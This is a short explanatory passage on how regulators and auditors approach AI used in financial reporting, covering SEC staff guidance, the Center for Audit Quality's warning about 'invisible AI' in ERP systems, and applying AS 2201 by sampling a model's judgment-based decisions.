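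SEC staff expect to issue reminders and questions about AI in financial reporting, not detailed rules, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders Not Prescriptive Rules for Financial Reporting*. They point companies to COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance for management. On August 4, the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents US audit firms, warned about "invisible AI", meaning AI in ERP systems that can influence a company's financial reporting without anyone having decided to rely on it.

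Auditors therefore have to apply the existing standards to AI controls. AS 2201 treats automated controls as generally lower risk, but also directs auditors to consider how much judgment a control involves. Deciding whether a supplier's letter justifies a higher price takes judgment even when a model does it, so auditors have good reason to sample the model's decisions much as they would a clerk's.
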